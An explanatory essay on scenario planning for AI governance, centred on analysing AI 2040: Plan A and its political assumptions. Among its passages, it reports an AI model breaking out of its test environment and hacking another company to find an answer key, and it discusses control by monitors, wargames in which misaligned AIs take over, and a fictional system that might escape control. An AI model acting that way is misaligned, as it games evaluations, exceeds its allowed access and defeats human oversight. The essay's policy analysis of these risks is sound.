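# Scenario planning for transformative AI governance: testing a policy versus assuming its political success

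## What is a scenario, and what kinds are used to plan for advanced AI?

Scenario planners prepare for an uncertain future by writing concrete accounts of how events might unfold and working out what they would do in each. Armies, oil companies, climate researchers and governments have used this method. In recent years, people who work on AI governance (the laws, institutions and agreements that steer how companies and states build and use AI) have also used it to plan for transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society and the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some of their scenarios extend to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.

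Many proposed policies for advanced AI depend on a large political change, such as an agreement between the United States and China. A scenario can help test whether such a policy would work. It can also skip the hardest part by having the two governments sign in an early chapter. Distinguishing these two uses requires clear terms, but the field's terminology is confusing. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) repeats a complaint from 1991 that few futures techniques have caused as much confusion as scenarios.

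### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a concrete, internally consistent account of how events might unfold. It need not be a forecast, which states what its author expects to happen, with or without a probability.

In practice, the line between scenarios and other statements about the future is less clear. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a guide for climate researchers, lists four features that scenarios tend to have and other such statements tend to lack. Scenarios describe many aspects of a situation together, they leave out most of the detail, they usually come in sets of two to seven, and their writers claim less confidence. None of these features is essential. The guide adds that any serious use of a scenario presumes it is likely enough to justify busy people's time. So a writer who says "this is not a prediction" is claiming less likelihood,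 but still some.

One reason to use scenarios is that AI is hard to forecast. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI governance, points out that forecasters like to start from how often similar events have happened before, but many questions about advanced AI have no obvious set of similar events. The group still presents scenarios as a complement to forecasts, and its reason seems right. Most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so anyone choosing between strategies will want to know which scenarios are more likely.

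### One small policy, five exercises

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that bars companies from releasing a powerful AI model until an outside laboratory has tested it for dangerous abilities.

A forecaster would estimate how likely the law is to pass by a given date, or how many models will fail the test in its first year, and could later check the estimate against what happened.

An exploratory scenario starts from present conditions and describes what could follow. Its writer might assume the law passes and then trace several paths. Developers might comply, and the laboratory might catch a real problem. Developers might instead keep their strongest models for internal use, which the law does not cover because it applies only to release. Or the queue for testing might grow so long that the legislature starts granting exemptions. The writer does not have to think any of these paths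 is the most likely.

A design exercise, or normative scenario, works backward from a desired outcome to what people would have to do to reach it. The outcome might be a year in which every powerful model on the market has passed a competent test. To get there, someone must train and pay the testers, developers must give them access, and a majority must vote for a law requiring the test. Such an exercise is good for finding steps that everyone had forgotten, but listing a step is not evidence that anyone will take it.

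A stress test checks how a policy performs under adverse conditions that its proposer does not control. For a law meant to keep dangerous models off the market, the analyst leaves the text as drafted and asks whether it would still work if a foreign rival put an untested model online for anyone to download, or if the laboratory that inspects AI companies lost half its staff to them.

In a wargame, teams of people play actors such as an AI developer, a regulator and a foreign government, and each team responds to what the others do. The developer's team may well find a loophole that the policy's drafters missed, because it is trying to win. But the outcome depends on who is playing, and another group might never find the same loophole.

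Strictly speaking, stress tests and wargames are ways to use scenarios. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program notes that a crisis game needs a scenario to describe the crisis, which the players then respond to.

### Kahn, Wack and Robinson

Wargaming is the oldest of these practices. Prussian officers trained with formal wargames in the 19th century. In the 1940s and 1950s, researchers adapted the idea to international crises, mainly at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. Participants had to respond to a sketch of a difficult situation. The researchers took the word "scenario" from film and theatre, where it means a plot outline with just enough detail to convey the story and characters.

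Accounts of the method's origin, such as SRI's *Scenario planning*, usually credit Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, described a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". He valued scenarios because they force analysts to work through details they would otherwise skip and reveal branching points, where a critical choice sends events one way or another. He denied that they were predictive. Both defenders and critics of a bold political scenario can cite his advice on plausibility. He wrote that the decision-makers in a scenario should behave as analysts believe real ones are likely to, but also that analysts should not stick to the most plausible course, since real sequences of events have repeatedly looked implausible even in hindsight.

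Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where, according to Harvard Business Review (2013), he developed it with his colleague Edward Newland. Since 1965, Shell had used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that his first attempts at an alternative were of little use. For France, he combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of the country's restrictive oil rules, into four scenarios that did not help anyone make decisions.

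The set that he showed to Shell's top managers in September 1972 did better. One family of scenarios described a coming disruption of the oil supply. A second described worlds in which the disruption did not arrive, to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. Wack's team called one of these the "three-miracles" scenario. First, enough new oil would have to turn up in every producing region at once, although Shell's exploration staff gave each region on its own only a 30 per cent chance. Second, the world would never need spare capacity, because there would be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand. Third, the producing countries would willingly drain their reserves to suit their customers. Wack wrote the scenario to expose this last political assumption, which his colleagues did not know they were making. He labelled it "sociopolitical" and complained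 that it projected the values of the consuming countries onto the producers.

The oil embargo came in the autumn of 1973, two years before the date in Shell's scenarios. By Wack's count, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres had really acted on the warning. Wack was also an insider describing a success, so his account is better evidence of how the method is supposed to work than of how often it works.

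Shell had to adapt to a world it could not change much. A government with an environmental goal, by contrast, may want a future that present trends lead away from. For such cases, the Canadian researcher John Robinson developed backcasting, which means working backwards from a desired future. *Futures under glass: a recipe for people who hate to predict* (Robinson, 1990) proposed it for national environment and development problems over 20 to 100 years. The analyst sets a target, then tries to build a path connecting it to the present, and so learns whether the target is feasible, what it would cost and what else would have to be true. Design exercises in AI governance descend more from backcasting than from Shell's scenario planning.

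### Sorting scenarios by their question

By the 2000s there were at least nine published schemes for classifying scenarios. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) probably has the most useful one for AI policy, because it sorts scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. Each question covers two types of scenario, which Goeminne and Mutombo describe in full in *The Field of Scenarios*. The last column of the table applies these types to the testing law.

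| Main question | Type | Applied to the testing law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What will happen? | Forecast | Will the law pass, if events take their most likely course? |
| What will happen? | What-if | When will the next models come out if the law passes, and when if it fails? |
| What can happen? | External | What could the AI industry look like in 2030, whatever the legislature does? |
| What can happen? | Strategic | What could follow if the legislature passes the law? |
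| How can a target be reached? | Preserving | How could existing regulators get every model tested? |
| How can a target be reached? | Transforming | How could every model get tested if existing institutions stand in the way? |

Kahn did not count predictions as scenarios, so he would have objected to the top two rows. Börjeson and colleagues knew this but included predictions anyway, arguing that many practitioners call them scenarios.

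External scenarios leave out the user's own policies, which the user writes separately and tests against each scenario. Transforming scenarios are for cases where adjustments within the present order will not reach the target and some trend has to break. A policy that depends on rival powers starting to cooperate belongs in this category. Goeminne and Mutombo give 25 to 50 years as the usual span for such work. AI scenarios often allow less than ten, which leaves much less time for a political order to change.

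In practice, scenarios often combine several kinds. A single document can forecast the technology, explore how companies might react and design the government's response, so readers have to work out which question each part answers.

### Policy, condition, outcome

A policy is what the planner chooses. A condition is something the planner does not choose that affects the result. An outcome is the result of the policy and the conditions together, and people judge the policy by it.

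The distinction is a simplified version of one in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND study by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes on how to make policy for the very long term. In their example, about economic growth and the environment, the policy was a pollution tax. The conditions included growth rates, population and the resilience of nature, and the outcomes were changes in income, length of life and environmental quality. A fourth element, the relationships, described how the other three affect one another. They also put "future decisionmakers" among the conditions, with their values, information and capabilities. Today's planner may influence them but cannot choose what they will want.

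Some conditions are much more certain than others. Wack gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. People downstream can't choose whether the flood comes, but they can know roughly which day it will arrive, whereas political conditions are rarely that certain.

For the testing law, the policy is the text of the law. Conditions include the speed of AI progress and whether other countries pass similar laws. The outcome is how many dangerous models reach the public.

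Whether the passing of the law counts as a policy, a condition or an outcome depends on who is planning. It is a policy for a party leader with a safe majority, a condition for a laboratory director who must decide how many testers to hire before the vote, and an outcome for a campaigner who has worked towards it for years. Convergence Analysis makes the general point that what one actor must treat as fixed, another may be able to change.

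An agreement between the United States and China is harder to classify because no single actor can choose it. Each government can choose what to offer and whether to sign, but the other's consent is a condition. For a research group outside both governments, the whole agreement is a condition or an outcome it hopes to bring about. If the group's plan cannot be adopted or cannot work without the agreement, the agreement is also a political precondition of the plan. If the group writes the agreement into the policy ("both countries agree to slow down") and then reports that the policy works, part of the policy's apparent success is the success of a negotiation that the scenario never examined.

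### Recent scenarios about AI

Recent work on AI covers most of this range. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a very detailed story, with dates, in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. Its writers called it their "best guess", so it is a forecast in the form of a story, and Kahn might not have called it a scenario. It has no particular client. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, explained on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had found no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through.

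*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five exploratory scenarios that range from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion, each with two endings. They are for policymakers who want to test their policies against several futures, and the Centre describes them as "not predictive". The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for civil servants across the British government, also contains five exploratory scenarios. These are external scenarios, which leave out any action by the UK government so that departments can add their own policies, and they come without likelihoods. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a design exercise, which its writers call a recommendation, not a prediction.

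## What does AI 2040: Plan A propose, and which political events does it assume?

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published it on 9 July 2026. The group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and Plan A describes what the group thinks people should do instead.

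The six listed authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario, reports that Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content. Press coverage tends to lead with Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group. He contributed many of the main ideas and wrote much of the story. Dean led the work on verification and the economy, Halstead modelled secret AI projects, and Lifland managed the project. The main text runs to 90 pages, with more than a dozen supplements on topics ranging from covert chips to the government of outer space. The authors have revised the text since the launch, so figures differ a little between accounts.

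### What kind of document it is

*AI 2040: Plan A* recommends a plan that its authors don't expect governments to carry out, and predicts what would follow if governments did. The AI Futures Project's launch post calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". Greenblatt says the plan "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile, in a comment reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Kokotajlo told the legal publication Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend".

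Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, gives a more exact rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, America is wise "by narrative fiat" and makes only good choices, while everyone else has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they have a reason to. Alexander was speaking for himself, but his rule is a good guide to the scenario's politics. The scenario assumes American wisdom without testing it, but has to explain China's decisions.

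*AI 2040: Plan A* was written mainly for policymakers in Washington. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. He told Semafor that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion. The purpose Alexander remembers best is to set a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining programme, voters can ask where it leads and whether that is as good as Plan A. The day after the launch, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, asked for more "prescriptive" scenarios so that people could compare rival plans at the same level of detail.

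### From the 2028 election to superintelligence

In AI 2040: Plan A, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that does little to change the race between companies. By 2028, the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget, and AI dominates the presidential election. The candidates argue over several plans. The scenario doesn't specify who wins, but it assumes that the winner carries out the plan he or she campaigned on.

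In the main storyline, that plan is a deal with China. In 2029, the new president declares that the race to superintelligence must end and proposes international cooperation, and China accepts. The two governments first try to find the world's AI chips. In the procedure Hamamoto describes, the owners of large data centres and their suppliers, including chip factories, publicly declare their big purchases and sales. The declarations start with companies that have bought the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), worth about $100 million, and within a year cover every company with more than about 2,800. Analysts from many countries compare the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of 2029, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of its computing power.

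Meanwhile, all new training stops. Companies can keep running the models they already have, but the two governments refit each other's existing data centres with devices that check for new training. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined the agreement, and its members call themselves the Consortium.

Training restarts in 2030, in the open and under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. Kokotajlo stresses that the following years would not feel slow. The American economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032. Most people lose their jobs over the decade, and the government uses fees on computing power and robots to pay every adult a "citizen's dividend".

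In 2035, AI matches or beats the top human experts in every field, and the Consortium pauses development at that level. Up to this level, safety depends mainly on control. Guards and technical limits keep the AIs inside secure data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. According to Astral Codex Ten, these measures would not contain a superintelligence. The Consortium therefore uses the pause and a vast workforce of expert-level AIs to work on alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people intend.

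In 2040, regulators begin to loosen the limits. Institutions hand over more and more to AIs that people have come to trust, until humans could no longer shut them all down. Superintelligence follows. Alexander says it comes so soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them until 2100. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment isn't solved. So the political agreement might have to last much longer than the eleven years in the story.

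### The four principles

The Consortium's rules follow four principles. The first is to buy time. AI 2040: Plan A aims to prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster than people can follow. Under the plan, members slow down whenever they need more time to be confident that the next step is safe.

The plan's second element is total research transparency, which Kokotajlo treats as the foundation of the deal. Data centres that serve customers stay private, and engineers can limit the connections between their chips so that training a model there would be extremely inefficient. Data centres that train new models publish what they do, except for the weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. Kokotajlo expects outside scientists and rival companies to spot dangerous methods that a small regulator might miss, or might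 ignore because a company had captured it. They could also find out whether a company had trained its chatbot to favour a candidate in an election.

The third principle, wide diffusion, mostly follows from the other two. If the leading companies move slowly and publish their methods, others will catch up. AI 2040: Plan A aims for dozens of companies in many countries to reach the frontier, so that no chief executive or president controls the world's only advanced AI.

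The fourth principle, reversibility, deals with a danger that the rest of the plan creates. Because the world keeps building AI chips during the slow years, a collapse of the deal would restart the race with perhaps 100 times as much computing power, and Kokotajlo guesses that AI research would go about ten times faster. The Consortium therefore prefers progress from larger training runs to progress from better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm once it is out. This preference is in some tension with the rule that everyone publishes their research.

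Reversibility also requires new data centres that are easy to destroy, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's army, and China builds its own in Canada. Each side also has a kill switch for the other's new chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a version in which American chips need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. If the deal broke down, both countries would lose what they had built since signing it, which is meant to give them less reason to fire missiles at each other.

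### Plans B, C, D and S

AI 2040: Plan A compares its proposal with four other courses that an American president could take in 2029. The last column of the table gives Lifland's median estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, of the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over the world. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

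| Plan | What the United States does | Estimated time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D, "Race to ASI" | Lets its companies go at close to full speed | About 1 year |
| C, "Burn the Lead" | Has the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years |
| B, "Fight China" | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the longer lead on safety | 2 to 3 years |
| A, "Verified Slowdown" | Makes a deal with China that each side can check | About 6 years |
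| S, "Shut It All Down" | Makes a deal to halt frontier AI for at least a few years | No estimate |

AI 2040: Plan A describes Plan D as the default and rates it more likely than Plan A. Plan C gains little time because American companies are, by Kokotajlo's estimate, only about six months ahead of Chinese ones. A version of Plan C with domestic regulation gains slightly more, about a year and a half.

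Plan B ranges from strict export controls to cyberattacks and missile strikes. In the authors' scenario, the government merges the main American AI companies into one project under the president. Sabotage escalates, and by 2031 the president's advisers press for a choice between handing control to the AIs and moving towards war. The authors think even a well-run Plan B would be much worse than Plan A or Plan S. They are sympathetic to Plan S, but Zvi reports that they do not recommend it because they expect a complete halt to be unstable and hard to win support for.

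The list leaves out some options. For example, Kokotajlo himself points out that the United States could slow down alone and hope that China does the same.

### The political preconditions, in order

Plan A depends on at least six political events, some of which must happen more than once. The table shows which events Plan A explains, which it asserts without explaining, and which it leaves open.

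| What has to happen | Status in the scenario |
| --- | --- |
| An alarmed US president chooses the deal | Alarm explained, choice asserted, election winner left open |
| AI companies comply | Enforcement explained, political consent asserted |
| China wants a deal | Explained |
| Each country admits the other's inspectors | Method explained, American consent asserted |
| Third countries agree | General incentives explained, consent of the host countries largely asserted |
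| Later US administrations keep the deal | Incentives explained, electoral politics largely left open |

The president's alarm is fairly easy to believe. Kokotajlo argues that even if AI growth slows, the companies' spending will reach startling levels by 2028. His case grew stronger in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company to look for an answer key. But a frightened president could just as well choose Plan B or Plan C. The president in the story chooses Plan A because the authors recommend it. A commenter on the launch post noticed that the story also assumes politicians will by then see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem. The commenter thought most politicians see them as completely separate.

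Plan A may also depend on Congress passing a strong AI law before the deal, a step the original story does not include. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regrets writing a story in which almost nothing important happens until China signs. He now thinks the United States should regulate AI at home first and then invite China to match it, and in August the group published tentative proposals for doing so.

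AI 2040: Plan A would have AI companies stop training for a time and publish their most valuable methods, and dozens of competitors would catch up. The plan explains in detail how governments could catch a company that cheated. Only a few firms design AI chips, only a few factories make them, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that the most advanced factories need. Owners of untraced chips would get an amnesty and cash for coming forward.

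It is less clear why the companies would let the policy pass, since in the story they are among the largest in the world by 2028 and would presumably lobby hard. In Alexander's account, the two governments "simply tell" the chip companies whom they may sell to. Kokotajlo is encouraged by a petition that appeared after the launch, in which about 1,000 AI company employees said the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other governments. He says OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. That is some evidence of goodwill, though a company gives up much less by accepting that a government should have this power than by publishing its research.

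AI 2040: Plan A devotes far more work to explaining China's consent, as one would expect from Alexander's rule. In the story, Chinese leaders have the same worries as American ones, including unemployment, social disorder and an AI that nobody controls. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position, and they fear what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. These are good reasons for China to want some deal, but weaker reasons to accept this one, which would put American inspectors inside its data centres.

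The case for inspection is mostly technical. 80,000 Hours reports that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and checking would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander says the equipment does not exist yet and would take one or two years to prepare, so work on it would have to start before the president makes the offer.

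The political side is harder. In Plan B, another storyline by the same authors, other countries ask how they can check what the United States is doing and get no satisfactory answer, because the United States won't let foreign inspectors into its data centres. In Plan A, Chinese inspectors enter them within a year. The same technology could be available in both storylines, so the difference must come mainly from the president's willingness to admit inspectors, which Plan A assumes.

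The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea hold essential parts of the chip supply chain, and Kokotajlo says only that they would "hopefully" join. Most other countries would join for access to the AIs, data centres on their own soil and a share of the new wealth. In 2035, the dividend is about $1 million for an American adult but only $9,000 for someone abroad, which AI 2040: Plan A calls "a concession to political reality". Alexander does not think the wider membership is strictly necessary, since few other countries can do much with AI on their own.

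Canada and Mongolia, however, would be hard to replace, and they would be taking an unusual risk by hosting data centres put there because a foreign army could easily seize them. Kyle Corbitt, a critic whom Zvi quotes, could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on those terms, however good the economics. Zvi thinks they might if the money were right. The kill switches provide a partial fallback, because they would work wherever the data centres were.

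Finally, the deal has to survive American elections. A president who takes office in January 2029 can serve until January 2037 at the latest, so at least one successor has to maintain the agreement until 2040. That successor could take office as early as January 2033. Alexander's precedents are mixed. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before lapsing in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted less than three years before a new American president abandoned it.

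AI 2040: Plan A gives later presidents reasons to stay in the deal. Voters would be receiving the dividend, and a country that broke the deal could lose all the data centres it had built since signing. Both incentives grow as the payments rise and more of the economy comes to depend on the new data centres. They would be weakest in the first few years, when an opponent of the deal could most easily campaign on leaving it.

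## How does a scenario test a policy, and what may it assume?

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 blog post from the AI Futures Project, asks people who propose policies for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which their policy makes the world better. The group published the post nine months before its own scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would have to pass the same test. It thinks many proposals would fail. The writer of a story has to show how each step leads to the next, including difficult steps that someone arguing in general terms can leave out. Scenario planners usually explore many futures, whereas scenario scrutiny looks for weak points in a single plan.

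The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. In game theory, equilibrium means that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. If a company or a foreign government in the story could do better by acting differently, the writer has to let it do so or explain why it doesn't. Real actors miss opportunities through ignorance or poor coordination, and the group accepts this if the writer gives the reason.

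### What the method should catch

Writing a scenario can reveal that a proposal has no content or rests on a bad analogy. Someone who calls for the "democratic, multinational development" of human-level AI may have no idea what that would look like in practice. The case for retraining workers displaced by AI relies on an analogy to earlier waves of automation, when retraining helped. A writer who has displaced office workers move into manual jobs must then work out how soon automated researchers will solve robotics and those jobs will be automated too.

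A proposal can also leave out what to do after it succeeds. Many American strategies aim to beat China to human-level AI. The post quotes Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who asks "Then what?" If the United States wins and China starts a crash programme that will catch up in a year, the goal of winning the race doesn't determine whether the Americans should spend that year hacking Chinese projects, license the technology to China, or just enjoy the economic growth.

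The group's most developed example is a liability law, which would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause, set in the world of *AI 2027*. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using a system named Agent-4 to speed up its own research fiftyfold, without knowing whether Agent-4 is aligned. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would give up the company's two-month lead over a Chinese rival. A liability law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it does little to resolve this dilemma.

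The AI Futures Project accepts two defences of liability. Supporters of liability may be worried about a different problem, such as criminals misusing AI, where courts would still exist afterwards to make the developer pay. Or they may see liability as one modest part of a larger package. In that case, the group suggests writing a scenario in which the law does matter, then asking how much the writer had to change the default picture of the future to get there. The same question is worth asking about ambitious plans, including the group's own.

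The post also describes a mistake the group caught in its own work. In the story that became AI 2040: Plan A, the writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. So, earlier in the story, they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. The group says this also changed the policies it was recommending at the time.

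This is probably the best evidence that the method works, although it comes from the people who promote it. Kokotajlo has since described the technology as less essential. He told 80,000 Hours that the two countries could start today by sending people to every data centre to check by hand that the chips were off, and that the technology would mainly spare them the cost of idle chips.

A reader of the 2025 post objected that the equilibrium question fails for leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export policies seemed to the reader to follow ego or whim. If Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television, the reader argued, the two nations' incentives would hardly change, but American policy would shift massively. The reader has a point, but a writer who can appeal to a leader's temperament can justify almost any turn in the plot, including a sudden offer of peace. The group's demand for an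 explicit reason limits this only a little.

### What one good story shows

The AI Futures Project compares a story about a policy to the blueprint and structural calculations that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client should demand these documents because they make unrealistic bids easier to spot, but should not award the contract to every firm that submits them. Likewise, the project does not treat a good story as proof of a good policy.

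A story in which a policy succeeds shows that the policy works under at least one set of conditions. A stress test covers a range of conditions that the proposer does not choose. For example, one writer can tell a coherent story in which the testing law from the first section catches a dangerous model, and another can tell an equally coherent story in which an untested foreign model makes the law irrelevant. A legislator cannot learn from these stories how likely either outcome is.

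Failing this test is stronger evidence about a policy than passing it. If a policy's supporters can choose every condition and still can't write a plausible story in which it solves the hard problems, something is probably wrong with the policy. The AI Futures Project calls this "a big red flag". Passing is weaker evidence the more favorable conditions the writer had to assume, and readers can't always spot those assumptions. The group admits that a scenario doesn't show which of its details the conclusion depends on.

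The group's remedy is to ask what would happen in the finished story if alignment were much harder than the writer expects, if a chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if AI took longer to arrive and China had time to build its own chip industry. Each question is a small stress test because it adds a condition the writer would rather not have.

AI 2040: Plan A includes some tests of this kind. For example, it assumes that China cheats as hard as it can. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes the worst case, in which China hides 1.5 per cent of its computing power from inspectors and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. Plan A calculates that this project would need more than ten years to give China a decisive advantage. This result gives the deal a deadline, because the Consortium has to finish its work on alignment before a hidden project could catch up.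 The calculation depends on Plan A's model of AI progress, and a much more efficient training method could bring the deadline forward.

The British government more clearly separates writing scenarios from defending the policies being tested. The Government Office for Science first developed its AI scenarios in 2023, and departments have since used them to stress-test their own policies.

### Friedman's objection

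The 2025 post promised to "stress-test" the group's recommendations by writing a scenario. In his July 2026 newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman replied that such a scenario "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends".

Friedman knows that the authors call Plan A a recommendation. He cites their own estimates, in which individual authors give the deal a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening and, if it is made, a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He thinks these admissions make the document more honest but also expose its main problem. In his view, the authors treat geopolitics as a disturbance around a technical system of inspections and chip counts, when the difficult part is keeping that system acceptable to rival states, companies and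 future governments as power shifts between them. Much of his essay argues that there may be no bargain that suits both countries and that neither could carry out its side, but the objection to assuming political success would stand even if he were wrong on both points.

The objection is strong because the rest of the plan depends on the agreement. Like the political assumption that Shell's "three-miracles" scenario exposed, this one is easy to overlook. The agreement appears as an event in 2029, so a reader absorbed in the story could mistake it for one of the results.

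The group's own equilibrium question also raises a problem here. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post asked why candidates in 2028, competing to offer dramatic ideas about AI, wouldn't promise to take over the AI companies. The reader thought the simplest solution would win, and pointed out that the United States once banned alcohol. Plan B does merge the main companies under the president, but as part of a struggle with China. In the main storyline, the authors don't have to show why a deal with China would win more votes than a takeover, because they chose to recommend the deal.

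The same reader asked the authors to at least list their political assumptions, and they do have a supplement on this. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that anything that is not a main recommendation counts by default as a prediction. Under that rule, China's acceptance is a prediction that readers can challenge.

Some details mix recommendation with prediction. The authors recommend a citizen's dividend with some foreign aid, but the low payments to foreigners are mostly a prediction, and Kokotajlo would prefer equal payments in the long run. He admits that the team could have made this clearer. According to Zvi, Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped to critique drafts, found it hard to tell which parts of the plan were aims and which the authors had included for realism.

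### Adoption, durability and effectiveness

Taken literally, Friedman's rule is too strict. Analysts often assume that a law has passed so that they can study what it would do. To see what this assumption leaves out, it helps to divide the success of a policy into three questions. Adoption is whether governments will put the policy in place. Durability is whether it will last, and effectiveness is whether it will do its job while it lasts. If success means that the policy lasts long enough to do its job, then:

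P(success) = P(adopted) × P(lasts, given adopted) × P(works, given adopted and lasting)

A scenario that opens with a signed agreement sets the first factor, the chance of adoption, to 1, but its writer can still learn a lot about effectiveness and durability. For the testing law, a story that starts the day after the vote could reveal the loophole for internal use, which is a failure of effectiveness, and the gradually expanding exemptions, which are a failure of durability. The writer could not learn from it whether the law will pass.

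The work on Plan A has produced findings of both kinds. On effectiveness, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the most likely failure, once the plan is in place, is that regulators approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly think it is safe. He expects this to happen early if it happens at all, before regulators have built up their skills, and one branch of the story covers it. His second worry is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI. The countries would then stop showing each other their research, and each would have reason to fear that the other had started racing again.

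The group has also run about 100 wargames. In about ten of them, the organisers told players that the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A, but the players still had to work out the details and decide whether to go through with it. These games went much better on average than the others. In one, however, the players limited computing power without making research transparent, and after several years they had made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening roughly twice. The organisers therefore learned how the plan could fail even though they had assumed the initial agreement.

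They learned almost nothing about whether the two governments would reach such an agreement, and a hundred more games with the same opening would not help. Friedman is right about adoption, but his objection doesn't invalidate what the authors found about the rest.

Assuming that a policy is adopted affects more than the question of adoption, because the three questions are not independent. The way a policy comes into force affects how long it lasts. A president who has won over Congress and the AI companies will leave a sturdier agreement than one who forces it through after a narrow victory. A writer who skips the struggle over adoption doesn't know who lost, how angry they are or what they were promised, and so has to guess the starting conditions for testing durability.

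Negotiators might also sign a different deal from the one in the scenario. Kokotajlo says the group has no strong opinion about which concessions the two sides would trade. He guesses that total research transparency is the least likely part of the plan to happen, and players left it out in the game that went wrong. If the two governments gave up transparency to reach an agreement, many of the scenario's findings about effectiveness would no longer apply.

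A third difficulty comes from the rule that America is wise by narrative fiat. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies this rule to the whole story, not just to the decision in 2029. If America makes only good choices until 2040, and keeping the deal is a good choice, then the authors have assumed much of the deal's durability on the American side. Alexander sees the problem and asks what would supply the political will in the 2030s. He says the authors' "excuse" is that AI forecasting tools will help voters and politicians foresee the results of their decisions. They may, but this is another favourable assumption. The authors have tested the deal more thoroughly against Chinese cheating than against an American president who wants to leave it.

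A writer may therefore assume that governments adopt a policy when the claim is that it would work if adopted. After that, everyone in the scenario has to follow their own incentives, including the government that adopted the policy. The writer should also assume adoption for rival policies. Lifland does this when he compares Plans A through D. As Hamamoto reports, he assumes that the government attempts each plan from early 2029, and the authors separately estimate how likely each one is to happen.

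Friedman's alternative also depends on assumptions. He would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. He would also have the United States pass laws that can survive a change of leadership, which Congress might refuse to do. His steps are smaller, so each is easier to believe and a failure at one would do less damage. But any scenario about international AI policy has to assume some political decisions.

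### Has politics moved this fast before?

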